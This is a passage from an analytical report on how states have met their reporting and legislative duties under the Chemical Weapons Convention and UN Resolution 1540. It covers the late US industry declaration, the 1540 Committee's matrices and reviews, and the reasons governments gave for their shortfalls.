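Punctuality can be a weak measure of a declaration's quality. Kenya met the deadline for declaring past activities every year from 2022 to 2025, but in July 2025 it was still among the states with no reported implementing law. Its officials may have used customs records or figures that firms gave them voluntarily, but without a legal duty on firms to answer, it is hard to know what those figures left out.

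### Plants that nobody declared

An undeclared plant is harder to find than a mismatched transfer. Routine inspections sometimes reveal gaps in a known plant's earlier declarations, but they don't cover undeclared plants.

Trade data can also help. Suppose the plant that uses 7.80 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical a year buys it abroad, and its government declares neither the plant nor the import. The OPCW would still learn from the exporting country's declaration that the chemical had entered the country. If the plant bought from a domestic supplier, no foreign government would have a matching figure.

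When a plant first appears in the declarations, the published lists may not show whether it is new. Kuwait's declaration for 2024 had an entry for Schedule 2 plant sites, but its declaration for 2022 did not. Kuwait may have gained a plant in between, or it may have overlooked one earlier. Any count of undeclared plants would be a minimum, because it would leave out those that have never been discovered.

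## Why did the United States declare its chemical industry three years late?

The United States missed the May 1997 deadline because no law yet required its firms to supply data. After Congress passed such a law, the government took more than 18 months to decide who would collect the data, to write the rules and to submit the first figures. About half of the delay arose in Congress and most of the rest between government departments.

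The United States submitted its initial declaration to the OPCW on 29 May 1997, the day of the deadline. The declaration covered the country's chemical weapons and old weapons factories but no commercial plants.

| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the initial declaration | 29 May 1997 | – |
| Implementing act becomes law | 21 October 1998 | 17 months |
| Executive order divides the work between departments | 25 June 1999 | 8 months |
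| Commerce Department issues regulations | 30 December 1999 | 6 months |
| First industry data are with the OPCW | By 8 May 2000 | 4 months |

### Seventeen months in Congress

The United States signed the treaty in January 1993, but Senator Richard Lugar did not introduce the implementing bill, the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997*, until 17 April 1997, 12 days before the treaty took effect. The Senate agreed to ratification a week after he introduced the bill, by 74 votes to 26.

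The bill then moved quickly for a while. According to the Congressional Record (1997), senators and their staff negotiated until one or two in the morning. The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 23 May, six days before the deadline.

The House of Representatives took until November, and it attached the measure to a separate bill, the *Iran Missile Proliferation Sanctions Act of 1997*, which would punish foreign firms for helping Iran build missiles (Congressional Record, 1997). Hardly anyone seems to have objected to the chemical weapons part. One speaker in the House debate said it was "strongly supported all across the political spectrum", even by the senators who had led the fight against the treaty. Its popularity may have hurt it, because the administration needed the law, and attaching it to the sanctions made them harder to veto.

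The combined bill reached the Senate calendar in January 1998 and stayed there for months. The administration was trying to get Russia, whose firms were the bill's main target, to tighten its export controls without imposing sanctions, according to *At One Year, CWC Progress Tempered by Limited Transparency* (Leklem, 1998). The Senate passed the bill on 22 May by 90 votes to 4. The House followed on 9 June by 392 to 22, according to *Clinton Administration Strongly Criticises Congress on Sanctions* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1998).

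President Clinton vetoed H.R. 2709 two weeks later. In his message, *Veto of H.R. 2709* (White House, 1998), he objected that the sanctions rested on too little evidence and would punish the transfer of a few grams of aluminium powder as severely as a major transfer. He asked Congress to pass the chemical weapons part on its own. Both chambers had passed the bill by more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but Congress did not override this one. The implementing act became law four months later as part of a large spending bill.

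### Delays between departments

The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* made the State Department the national authority but left the President to decide, by executive order, which departments would write the regulations. State and Commerce fought over the arrangements for about six months, in what the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Signs Order for CWC Implementation* called a "turf battle." Clinton signed the order in June 1999. It assigned Commerce to write the rules for firms and collect their data, and State to send the data to The Hague.

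The OPCW's list of November 1998 already showed that the United States had a national authority and had reported legal measures, but the country did not submit its industry declaration until a year and a half later.

Commerce published draft rules on 21 July 1999, less than four weeks after the order. Eighteen respondents sent about 400 comments, according to the *Final Regulatory Flexibility Analysis* (1999) by the Bureau of Export Administration, the part of Commerce responsible for the rules. One respondent wanted the rules to identify every chemical by its registry number. The Bureau replied that the rules covered at least 25,000 chemicals and that new ones appeared daily.

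Four respondents raised the problem of reporting old data, which the delay had made worse. Initial declarations had to include Schedule 2 activity for 1994, 1995 and 1996, so in 2000 firms would be reporting figures up to six years old, along with those for 1997 to 1999. The Bureau kept the requirement but excused firms in some cases where the records no longer existed. The United States may have permanently lost some of the data.

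The final rules, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), gave firms until 30 March 2000 to submit their declarations. By 8 May the government had declared 84 sites that handled the more sensitive chemicals, and inspections were due to start that month. The Commerce Department was still processing data on an estimated 475 other sites, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention* (2000), so the declaration was incomplete even three years late.

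Firms seem to have caused little of the delay. Levy (1999), in *Clinton's Record On Chemical And Biological Arms Control*, blames a "bureaucratic logjam" and credits the chemical industry with helping to win the ratification vote. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency ran seminars for industry from 1993 to 1995, with sample declaration forms, so companies had some warning of what the government would ask. The Commerce Department told a congressional committee that the burden would be modest even for the 140 or so firms with scheduled chemicals, most of which probably had much of the information already. Commerce had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports its claim, since the government spent 31 months past the deadline preparing its request and then gave firms three months to report.

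### What the delay did to other countries

The OPCW had planned to inspect American plants in 1999. When this proved impossible, it moved some of the inspections to other countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*. Those countries' governments resented having their firms inspected more than American ones.

Levy reports that European governments complained of having borne close to 60 per cent of the industry inspections in 1998. Europe's large chemical industry would have drawn a large share anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many extra inspections the late US declaration caused.

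Members also insisted that first visits to American sites come before repeat visits elsewhere. Because the American sites were closed to them, inspectors began to run short of work. They could have done two or three industry missions a week, but in June 1999 the OPCW's Director-General expected only "a token rate" for the rest of the year.

The delay weakened American diplomacy too. In 1998 the United States suspected that Iran, which had not yet declared, had a chemical weapons stockpile, and thought India's declaration left out work on nerve agents. It was in a poor position to press either government while it was breaking the treaty itself. One American official told Leklem that the situation "undercuts our leadership". Leklem also mentions reports that the American delay led several unnamed countries to resist pressure to ratify faster. The effect can't have been very large, since the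 treaty's membership grew from 108 to 126 between April 1998 and June 1999.

The friction continued under the new regulations. At the start of 2000, Commerce told the OPCW that it would host fewer industry inspections than the OPCW wanted, accept only one team at a time, and require at least a week between inspections. It cited shortages of money and staff, and the need to protect trade secrets. Back-to-back inspections had helped keep the OPCW's costs below expectations, so banning them was likely to make each American inspection more expensive.

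In May the Bureau expected 18 American sites to receive initial inspections that year. By then the OPCW had carried out more than 300 industry inspections in other countries, some at foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

### The limits that Congress added

The implementing act also restricts what inspectors may do in the United States. Critics at the time objected to three provisions, and the text Congress passed confirms two of their complaints.

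Section 307 lets the President refuse an inspection of any facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The main concern was the challenge inspection, a short-notice visit that one member can demand at any site in another, but the section covers routine inspections as well. The treaty doesn't let a state refuse a challenge inspection, although it lets the state shield sensitive equipment and information during the visit.

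Section 304 forbids sending samples from American sites to any laboratory abroad, though the treaty lets inspectors have samples analysed at certified laboratories elsewhere. The ban began as one of the Senate's conditions for ratification, and Senator Pete Domenici said in May 1997 that the implementing bill preserved it. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that inspectors carry their own equipment and would rarely need an outside laboratory. But those rare cases could be the ones where a country is accused of cheating.

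The third complaint is weaker. In April 1998 Leklem reported that the bill would allow only one inspection a year of a Schedule 2 or 3 plant, while the treaty allows two. In the final act, the limit applies only if the owner refuses entry and the government has to ask a judge for a warrant. The government must then show that the site has not had "more than 1 routine inspection" that year, which, read literally, permits a second inspection.

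Other provisions protect firms from their own government and from leaks. An FBI agent must accompany every inspection team, and staff of the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not. If an OPCW official deliberately leaks an American firm's secrets and causes it a loss for which the United States is liable, the official loses the right to enter the country, as do the official's spouse and young children. Section 402 exempts from reporting any substance that contains less than 10 per cent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical. A plant could make thousands of tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a 65 per cent solution without having to report it.

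The treaty also requires government approval for every Schedule 1 facility, but the Bureau found that the act gave it no power to refuse approval.

In April 1997 the Senate attached 28 conditions to its consent to the treaty (U.S. Senate, 1997). They require the government to withhold half of its annual contribution to the OPCW in certain cases, for instance if the OPCW doesn't waive the immunity of an official who has leaked American business secrets. Under the tenth condition, the treaty is in the national interest only if all members comply strictly, as measured "by performance and not by efforts, intentions, or commitments to comply". The United States itself fell short of that standard five weeks later, when it missed the deadline for declaring its chemical industry.

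Officials disagreed about how much these limits mattered. *CWC Implementing Legislation Passed by Senate* (Leklem, 1998) reports that administration officials disliked them but said none was a "treaty buster", because nobody was likely to use them. It also reports that OPCW officials were more worried. Levy feared that other states would copy the exemptions, but didn't name any that had. The limits probably added little to the delay, since the Senate passed its version of the bill in five weeks.

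### Did the punctual states legislate earlier?

Britain filed its declaration on 27 May 1997, France on 28 May and Canada on 29 May, and all three included their chemical industries. All three had ratified the convention by December 1996, but the United States had not, according to Environment Hawai'i's *U.S. Senate Has Not Yet Ratified International Chemical Weapons Treaty*.

Two of the three had their laws ready. Canada passed its implementing act in 1995 and Britain in 1996. The OPCW list of November 1998 shows no legislation for Canada, so a reader relying on the list alone would wrongly conclude that Canada declared on time without a law. France did declare before it had its main implementing law, which it passed only in June 1998. It must have obtained its figures under other powers or with the cooperation of firms. An early law was therefore the usual way to declare on time, though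 evidently not the only one.

An earlier law might not have been enough for the United States to declare on time. If Congress had passed the act on the day the treaty took effect, and every later step had taken as long as it actually did, the first industry data would have arrived in November 1998, still almost 18 months late. To meet the deadline at that pace, Congress would have had to pass the act by November 1995. This is a rough estimate, because the departments might have worked faster if the deadline had not already passed. But it suggests that the states that declared on time also had their forms, rules and division of work ready, and that the date of the law is only part of the explanation.

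Money, expertise and a cooperative industry are not enough to produce a timely declaration. The United States had all three, along with broad political support for the implementing law, and was still three years late. A single case can't show how often this happens, or whether a quarrel between departments would have mattered as much in a country where the government controls the legislature.

Such a long delay seems to have been unusual among rich states. Japan and the Netherlands each completed their declarations within a month of the deadline. All the founding members in Western Europe except Iceland had finished by early September 1997. The American delay probably also did more damage than most, because the OPCW had already scheduled inspections of American plants. Iceland was very late too, but its missing declaration could hardly have left inspectors without work.

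## How fully have states reported under Resolution 1540?

By March 2022, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent the 1540 Committee a first report, and the number was the same four years later. Few states keep their reports up to date, and the controls they describe are very incomplete. In 2016, the Committee's experts found evidence for just under half of the measures they looked for.

### First reports since 2004

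Resolution 1540 asked states to submit first reports by 28 October 2004, and 54 met the deadline, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Disappointed With Worldwide Response to WMD Resolution*. That was 28 per cent of the UN's 191 members at the time. The same share of the Chemical Weapons Convention's founding members submitted their initial declarations on time, although they had 30 days instead of six months and had to provide much more detail.

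The Convention's founding members then caught up faster than states reporting under Resolution 1540. About 17 months after their deadline, 83 per cent of the founding members had sent at least part of a declaration. In April 2006, almost 18 months after the resolution's deadline for first reports, 68 per cent of UN members had sent a report. The slower response to the resolution isn't surprising, because it applied to every state, while the founding members had chosen to join the Convention.

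| Date | First reports | Share of UN members | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2004 (deadline) | 54 | 28% | 137 |
| 5 December 2004 | 86 | 45% | 105 |
| 16 December 2005 | 124 | 65% | 67 |
| 20 April 2006 | 129 | 68% | 62 |
| 30 April 2011 | about 168 | 87% | 25 |
| 24 April 2016 | 176 | 91% | 17 |
| December 2020 | 184 | 95% | 9 |
| March 2022 | 185 | 96% | 8 |
| November 2025 | 185 | 96% | 8 |
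| March 2026 | 185 | 96% | 8 |

The December 2004 count comes from UN Security Council records, the next from the 1540 Committee (2005), and the April 2006 count from the Committee's first review. The 2011 and 2016 counts come from the Committee's *Review of the status of implementation of UN SC resolution 1540 (2004)* (2016). The 2020 count comes from the *UNSCR 1540 Resource Collection*, an online guide by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The last three come from the Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2022), its briefing of the same title (November 2025), and *Non-Proliferation* (2026) by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work.

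Most of the states that have reported did so early. About 120 had sent a first report by June 2005, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The number of states that had not reported fell from 62 in April 2006 to 25 five years later, and to eight after about eleven more years. Mozambique's report, the last to arrive, came in the year to March 2022.

The Committee wrote to the remaining eight states in June 2024 and again in September 2025, and its chair met several of them in 2024. None of the eight had reported by March 2026.

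The chair's briefings give the number of non-reporting states, eight, but don't name them. Horn Observer's *Somalia Fails to Submit Mandatory UNSCR Report*, an article on an East African news site, lists them as Chad, Eswatini, the Gambia, Guinea, Mali, Mauritania, North Korea and Somalia. The list is plausible because it has the right number of states and fits the Committee's regional figures. Of the 17 states that had not reported by April 2016, 13 were in Africa, three were in the Asia-Pacific region and one, Haiti, was in Latin America and the Caribbean. Haiti reported later that year after consultations with the 1540 Committee.

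At least four of the eight (Eswatini, the Gambia, Guinea and Somalia) have also been slow to meet their duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which North Korea never joined.

In January 2025 Somalia began a two-year term on the Security Council, which made it a member of the committee that is asking for its report. That August its representative praised the committee's outreach, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*.

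### How the experts turn a report into a matrix

In a tally of first reports, a report of a few pages counts the same as a full legal survey. The American report of 2004 ran to more than 60 pages. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, other states, particularly developing ones, gave far less detail and simply expressed support for the resolution.

Since 2005 the Committee has tried to make such reports comparable by having its experts fill in a matrix for each state. The experts start with the national report and add official information from other sources, such as published laws. The state can comment on the draft. The Committee then approves the matrix and publishes it if the state consents.

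The 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices* explains what the experts' marks mean:

- An "X" means that they found evidence of a relevant measure. It does not mean that the state has met the obligation in full.
- A "?" means that the law they found may be incomplete or not directly relevant.
- "NA" means that the field doesn't apply, because the state has specified through a binding agreement that it has no such materials or facilities.
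- A blank means that they had too little information to enter an X or a question mark.

The Committee insists that a matrix is not a measure of compliance. It is a tool for discussion with governments and for planning assistance.

A matrix for Bhutan, which the 1540 Committee (2020) approved that December, shows how the marks work. Bhutan sent its first report in August 2009 and more information in March 2013. The experts cite a customs law from 2017, after both submissions, so they must have learned about it another way, perhaps from an official website or from Bhutan's comments on the draft.

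The section on prohibitions covers 12 activities, such as making, acquiring and using weapons, for each of the three types of weapon, which gives 36 fields for laws and 36 for penalties. Bhutan has an X in 26 of the law fields and about half of the penalty fields. The legal basis for its prohibition on making chemical weapons is a clause of the 2008 constitution and the law that ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. The penal code punishes producing weapons of mass destruction with life imprisonment.

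Some of these entries are weaker than they look. For several activities, including the use of weapons, the experts cite the international convention against terrorist bombings. As they note, that convention covers only acts with terrorist intent, whereas Resolution 1540 has no such limit. The field recording whether Bhutan belongs to the convention is also blank.

Bhutan's entries on controls over materials are much sparser. The entries on accounting for chemicals are only question marks, next to an environmental law on handling hazardous substances. The field for licensing chemical facilities is blank. Of the 16 fields on border and export controls, three have an X (border control, law enforcement against trafficking, and transit), two have question marks, and 11 are blank. The blank fields include export licensing and a list of the goods that need a licence.

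A blank could mean that Bhutan has no such rule or that the experts found no information about one, so it is as hard to interpret as a missing annual declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The totals also do not adjust for a state's industry, trade or place in supply chains, so a missing control list counts the same for Bhutan as for a major exporter of chemicals. The Committee acknowledged in 2016 that taking such differences into account might be useful, but it also warned that traffickers can send goods through any country with weak controls.

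### What the reviews found

In 2016 each matrix had 332 fields for measures that the resolution requires, or 64,076 across all 193 states. The experts had recorded a measure in 30,632 of them, or 48 per cent. Seventeen states had more than 300 measures, and 110 had 150 or fewer.

States had done much more to prohibit weapons than to control the materials for making them. Subtracting the Committee's published total for prohibitions from its total for all measures gives the approximate share for the remaining measures, which cover accounting for materials, securing them, border checks and export controls.

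| Measures recorded in 2016 | All measures | Prohibitions | Controls on materials (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 28% | 48% | 22% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Asia-Pacific | 41% | 61% | 35% |
| Eastern Europe | 80% | 89% | 77% |
| Western Europe and others | 85% | 89% | 84% |
| All states | 48% | 66% | 42% |

Governments in Latin America and the Caribbean were quite likely to have criminalized the use of chemical weapons but much less likely to have rules on who may export the ingredients. This was the widest gap between the two measures in any region. Africa was weak on both, although its overall share had risen by ten percentage points since 2011.

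The experts recorded 51 per cent of the possible measures for nuclear weapons, 50 per cent for chemical weapons and 42 per cent for biological weapons. For prohibitions alone, they recorded 74 per cent for chemical weapons, 62 per cent for biological weapons and 61 per cent for nuclear weapons. The next table shows how many states had a law against each of five activities and how many had penalties or other means of enforcing it.

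| Activity | Nuclear: law / enforcement | Chemical: law / enforcement | Biological: law / enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 151 / 139 | 175 / 159 | 152 / 135 |
| Financing | 158 / 155 | 166 / 161 | 161 / 156 |
| Manufacture | 146 / 117 | 161 / 142 | 129 / 105 |
| Means of delivery | 41 / 37 | 116 / 93 | 105 / 68 |
| Transport | 110 / 104 | 106 / 106 | 97 / 95 |

States were most likely to have a law when another agreement already required it. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to ban the manufacture and use of chemical weapons, and many states had these bans. It does not require a ban on transport, and only 106 states had one. Laws on missiles and other means of delivering nuclear weapons were the rarest, partly because no treaty on nuclear weapons or terrorism covers these delivery systems. Resolution 1540 seems to have added fewer laws by itself than the overall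 totals suggest.

The average number of measures recorded per state rose from 93 in 2008 to 134 in 2011 and 159 in 2016. Some of the increase came from better record-keeping. The experts had added laws passed before 2010 that earlier matrices had missed, and had dropped some old entries. The number of states recorded as having a law against transporting chemical weapons rose from 50 to 106 in five years, and it seems unlikely that 56 states passed such a law in that time. States that publish their laws online probably also score better than states that don't, whatever the laws contain.

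The next comprehensive review was due before the Committee's mandate expired in April 2021. The pandemic disrupted the Committee's work, and the Security Council extended the mandate twice so that the Committee could finish the review, which it did in 2022. In November 2025, the chair summarised the review as finding that states had made significant progress but that full implementation remained "a long-term task", a phrase the Committee had also used in 2016.

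### How often do states update their reports?

By April 2016, 176 states had reported, but 63 of them had never updated their first report. Another 27 had sent two reports, and 86 had sent more than two.

Most of the reports date from the resolution's early years. The 1540 Committee had received 430 by April 2016, 331 of them between 2004 and 2008. By August 2025 the total had reached 539, according to the Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). Nine of the 109 new reports were first reports and the other 100 were updates, which is about 11 updates a year over a little more than nine years. At that rate, the average state would update its report about once every 17 years.

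The pace then slowed further. Between late March 2024 and early August 2025, only two states sent additional information. One was probably Laos, whose update is the only new national report listed in *What's New?* (2025), the Committee's log of changes to its website. Liberia, which hosted a UN-supported workshop on biological weapons in April 2026, had last reported in 2013, according to *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

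Governments are more willing to name an official whom the Committee can contact. The number of states with a contact point rose from 127 in 2020 to 157 in March 2026, leaving 36 without one. Bhutan named its first in June 2025, and Haiti did so in 2026, about ten years after submitting its first report. Naming a contact point is optional, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to name a national authority, and all but one have done so.

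A contact point can also be little more than a name on a list. The newsletter that announced Haiti's contact point lists the same Montenegrin official for both Montenegro and Argentina, evidently by mistake.

Far fewer states have written a voluntary action plan, which sets out what a government intends to do and in what order. The Committee had received 48 plans from 39 states by November 2025, only four more states than in March 2022.

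### The Committee's own limits

From the start, the Committee has had too few experts to assess states' reports. It had not yet hired them when the first reports fell due in October 2004. It now has nine posts for experts, but only six were filled in March 2026, or one for every 32 states. A speaker from the Stimson Center once told the Security Council that even nine experts "cannot hope to keep pace", according to a statement on the PeaceWomen website.

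States do not have to use a template for their reports, so an expert may have to search a long narrative for evidence on more than 300 separate points. The Committee last revised its optional template, the matrix, in 2017.

The Committee has also gone without a chair for long periods. Security Council members must agree each year on who will chair the Council's committees, and in 2025 they did not agree on a chair for this one until 29 May. Until then, whichever country held the Council's monthly presidency filled in. In 2026 the Committee again had no chair by its annual briefing on 16 March, so the United States gave the briefing as that month's Council President. At the meeting, Britain called for chairs to be appointed swiftly, according to the UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* (2026).

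In 2025 the Committee also failed to agree on a programme of work, despite six revisions of the draft. Every member must consent to its experts' proposals, and the United States accused Russia of using this rule to keep the experts away from training events and conferences. Russia replied that the experts must stay within their mandate. Britain's draft programme for 2026 avoided the contested subjects, and the Committee adopted it with minor changes.

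The number of first reports had already reached 185 by March 2022, so these quarrels can't explain why it has stopped rising. The quarrels may do more harm to the matrices. The next comprehensive review is due by December 2027. The Committee began updating the matrices for it in 2026 and asked states for new information by the end of May. Unless governments respond much more readily than they have in recent years, the experts will have to find most of the information themselves.

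## What caused the shortfalls?

The best explanation for the shortfalls is that governments give this work low priority. The government of a country with little chemical industry gains almost nothing from passing a law on chemical weapons and isn't punished for failing to pass one, so an election or the loss of one experienced official can delay the law for years. Shortages of money and staff also matter, but some very poor states have complete laws and some rich ones don't. Fear for trade secrets and objections to the Security Council's authority explain few of the remaining gaps.

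### The reasons governments gave

The OPCW listed the reasons for unfinished laws in 2005, and the OPCW did so again in 2025.

| Reason | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Too few legal drafters | Some states had no experienced drafters, or none with time | "A few" states lacked the expertise |
| Too few staff | Slowed a number of states, as did lack of money | Still a problem, made worse by frequent turnover |
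| Low awareness | Many states had to win support at home before drafting could begin | Still a problem in some states |
| Elections and changes of government | Some governments had to resubmit or redraft their bills | Officials had to brief new policymakers from the beginning |
| Crowded parliaments | The bill competed for time, especially in states undergoing reform | Not listed separately |
| War | Held back some states | Not listed |
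| Low priority | Not listed separately | Some governments had more pressing issues |
| Poor coordination and record-keeping | Not listed | A problem in several states |

Staff shortages, elections and low awareness have persisted as reasons for the shortfalls. The lack of legal drafters seems to matter less now, while poor record-keeping is a new complaint. War is missing from the reasons given in 2025, but it must still matter, since Afghanistan, Libya, Somalia and Syria were among the 27 states with no reported law that year.

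Neither list mentions trade secrets or the lack of a penalty. This is only weak evidence that they were not causes, since a government is unlikely to tell the OPCW that it ignored a duty because it expected no penalty. Some states gave no reasons in 2005. Comparing the explanations with what states did is a better test.

### The same states on three lists

The next table compares the states that had sent no initial declaration by November 1998, those with no reported law in July 2025, and those that have never sent a first report under Resolution 1540. The names in the last group come from Horn Observer.

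| | No initial declaration, 1998 | No reported law, 2025 | No 1540 report, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 34 | 27 | 8 |
| In Africa | 17 | 16 | 7 |
| Also on at least one other list | 10 | 10 | 7 |

The lists contain 54 different states. Twelve are on at least two lists, and Eswatini, the Gambia and Guinea are on all three.

Many of the states on the later lists had not joined the Convention by 1998, which makes the overlap look smaller than it is. Of the 27 states without a law in 2025, only 10 appear among the 118 members that the OPCW listed in 1998. Eight of those ten had sent no declaration, compared with about three expected if the two failures were unrelated. The other two, Kenya and Niger, had declared about three and six months late, respectively.

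Resolution 1540 shows the same pattern. Five of the eight states that never reported under it (Eswatini, the Gambia, Guinea, Mali and Mauritania) were members of the Convention in November 1998, and all five were on the list of missing declarations. Chad and Somalia joined the Convention later, and North Korea never joined.

Half of the 34 states that started badly had caught up by 2025, with complete laws by the OPCW's test. Nine had partial laws and eight had none. Of the 83 states that had declared something by November 1998, a much larger share had complete laws in 2025 (73 states, or 88 per cent).

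The twelve recurring states are Benin, Chad, Equatorial Guinea, Eswatini, the Gambia, Guinea, Malawi, Mali, Mauritania, Papua New Guinea, Somalia and Tanzania. All except Papua New Guinea are in Africa, and none has a large chemical industry. Most were also slow to take the first step of naming a national authority. The eight on both Convention lists had none on file in 1998, and four of them (Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Papua New Guinea and Tanzania) still had none in October 2005. By July 2025, six of the twelve had never formally told the OPCW anything about their laws.

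Many of the same governments fall short under both agreements, even though the agreements have different forms, staff and legal foundations. The cause is therefore probably something lasting about those governments, rather than a feature of either agreement or a temporary obstacle such as an election.

### Money, staff and legal drafters

Poverty is an obvious possible cause, since many of these states are poor. In July 2025, 31 per cent of the Convention's African members had no reported law, while every member in Eastern Europe and in the Western group had at least a partial one.

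The exceptions, however, are hard to explain by money alone. Burundi, one of the poorest countries in the world, has a complete law, as do Burkina Faso, the Central African Republic and Madagascar. The Bahamas and Barbados are high-income countries with no reported law. Equatorial Guinea exports oil and has belonged to the Convention since it took effect, but it last sent the OPCW an update on its laws in 2007.

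A country's size does not determine whether it passes the required laws either. Most of the Pacific islands have tiny civil services and little or no chemical industry, but their records differ. Eight had complete laws in July 2025: the Cook Islands, Fiji, Kiribati, Micronesia, Nauru, Niue, Palau and Samoa. Vanuatu had a partial law, and the Marshall Islands, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands, Tonga and Tuvalu had none. Niue, which has fewer than 2,000 people, joined the Convention in May 2005 and last updated the OPCW in 2010, so it apparently had a complete law within about five years. Papua New Guinea has millions of people and had been a member for 28 years, but the OPCW knew of no draft law there.

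A lack of drafters also does little to explain the shortfall in states that already have a draft. In October 2005, 69 members had not reported any legal measures, but 50 of them had drafts and were trying to enact them. By 2025, almost all of the states without a law had a draft. For most of them, getting the draft through cabinet and parliament was harder than writing it, and some told the OPCW that their drafts had been stalled for years.

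Staffing may matter more after a government has named its national authority. The OPCW found in 2005 that the authority in some states was only provisional and, without legal powers, could not carry out all its tasks. An office of one or two people may also have to start again if the official who understands the treaty leaves and the files are poor.

Capacity probably affects how long a government takes once it decides to act, and how easily the work stops when someone leaves, but it doesn't determine the outcome.

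### Parliaments, elections and war

A bill on chemical weapons has to go through many parts of government. In some countries the cabinet must approve the drafting before it begins. Government lawyers then write the text from a ministry's instructions, other ministries comment on it, and it goes to parliament, which has to fit it in among other business. An election during this process can send the bill back to an earlier stage.

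This explains delays of a few years quite well, but a delay of twenty years much less well, because most countries have four or five elections in that time, and each new parliament has another chance to pass the bill. Of the 69 states that had reported no measures in 2005, 49 had reported at least a partial law by 2025, and 20 had still reported none. Of the 27 states that now have no reported measures, 21 were already members in 2005, and 20 of those 21 are from this group.

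The exception is the Gambia, which was not among the 69 in 2005 but had no law in the OPCW's records in 2025. It may have reported administrative measures that no longer count, or one of the records may be wrong.

War has stopped some governments from legislating, but it doesn't explain every missing law. Somalia joined the Convention in 2013 after two decades of civil war, and chemical declarations were probably not a high priority. But Iraq, Mali, Sudan, the Central African Republic and Yemen have also had wars, and all have complete laws, although some may have passed them when there was less fighting. Benin, Malawi, Tanzania and Tonga have been mostly peaceful for decades and have no reported law.

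### Laws to compel firms, and ministries that don't share information

A missing law can also cause other failures, because without it firms have no duty to supply their figures. This matters a great deal in countries that have factories to declare, as the late American declaration showed.

A lack of legal power to penalise firms that fail to provide data can't explain most of the missing initial declarations. By October 2005, 149 states had sent full initial declarations but only 67 had that power, so at least 82 had declared without it. Many of them presumably had nothing to declare, and a government can say so without a law. Most of the 34 states that had not declared in 1998 probably had nothing to declare either. Iran was an exception, and Qatar and Trinidad and Tobago may have been too, since they have sizeable petrochemical industries.

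Poor communication between ministries can leave even a finished law unreported. In 2025 some states told the OPCW that they had no full overview of their own laws on the subject. The missing information may be in a customs code, a pesticide law or the criminal code, each under a different ministry. But unreported laws are unlikely to explain most of the gap, because almost all the governments without a reported law said they were still drafting one.

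A country can also have the right law and still not report it to another body. Mali has a complete law under the Convention that it could describe in a first report under Resolution 1540, but it has never sent one. Eswatini and Mauritania have also gone more than twenty years without reporting to the 1540 Committee, yet both sent the OPCW updates on their laws in the year to July 2025. They evidently have officials who can fill in an international questionnaire, so inability is a weak explanation for the missing reports.

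### Little industry and few secrets

States without declarable plants tend to finish last, even though they have the least to report and the fewest laws to pass. The simplest explanation is that their governments see little point. The OPCW now trains officials to answer "misconceptions" about whether their countries need such laws at all.

Rich countries are the best test of whether shortfalls have causes other than a lack of money or lawyers, because they have enough of both. Iceland, Andorra and San Marino are the only members of the Western group with incomplete laws, and none is known for its chemical industry. The OPCW says they have difficulty "prioritising" the legislation.

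Libya and Syria don't fit this pattern. Both had chemical weapons when they joined the Convention, so the treaty was highly relevant to them, but neither had a reported law in 2025. Both have also been through civil wars, which may have mattered more.

Low priority can also perpetuate itself. Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that a national law gives more people an institutional interest in the treaty. If he is right, a country without a law also lacks many of the officials and firms that would notice its absence. Passing one then depends on a small national authority persuading busy ministers to spend time on the bill.

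Fear for trade secrets is a poor explanation for the shortfalls in laws and declarations, because countries with large chemical industries have the most secrets to lose and yet have one of the best records. By July 2025, 127 states had reported full rules for protecting confidential information, slightly more than the 118 with full powers to collect data on Schedule 2 production. Governments that worry about secrets seem to pass laws to protect them. The fear had more influence on inspections, where it helped persuade the United States to limit what inspectors could do.

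### Objections to the Security Council's authority

States choose whether to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the 15 members of the Security Council imposed Resolution 1540 on every state. *Here's how the U.N. is working to stop terrorists* (Early and Nance, 2016) describes the resolution as a substantial expansion of the Council's powers, and states that had no part in the decision pushed back. The resistance was stronger because the United States had invaded Iraq a year earlier on the grounds that Iraq was developing weapons of mass destruction, and some governments feared that the Council would use the resolution to punish them.

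Other objections concerned fairness and cost. Slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, describe complaints from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Its members thought the resolution did too much to stop the spread of weapons and too little to make the states that already had them disarm. They also saw it as a way for rich countries to keep technology from poor ones. A brief from the Stimson Center calls the resolution a "sweeping, unfunded" mandate.

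The Council made some concessions before the vote. According to the Acronym Institute, the Council's five permanent members first agreed on a text. Discussions with other states and civil society then led to a version that supporters could present as also promoting disarmament.

These objections don't seem to explain the shortfalls, because the objectors don't appear to have the worst record. South Africa and Malaysia were early opponents, but by 2016 both were encouraging other governments to comply and paying for outreach. In a broader test, *Has UN Security Council Resolution 1540 Strengthened the International Nonproliferation Regime?* (2019), a doctoral dissertation at George Mason University, found that membership of the Non-Aligned Movement was associated with more implementation, after allowing for other factors.

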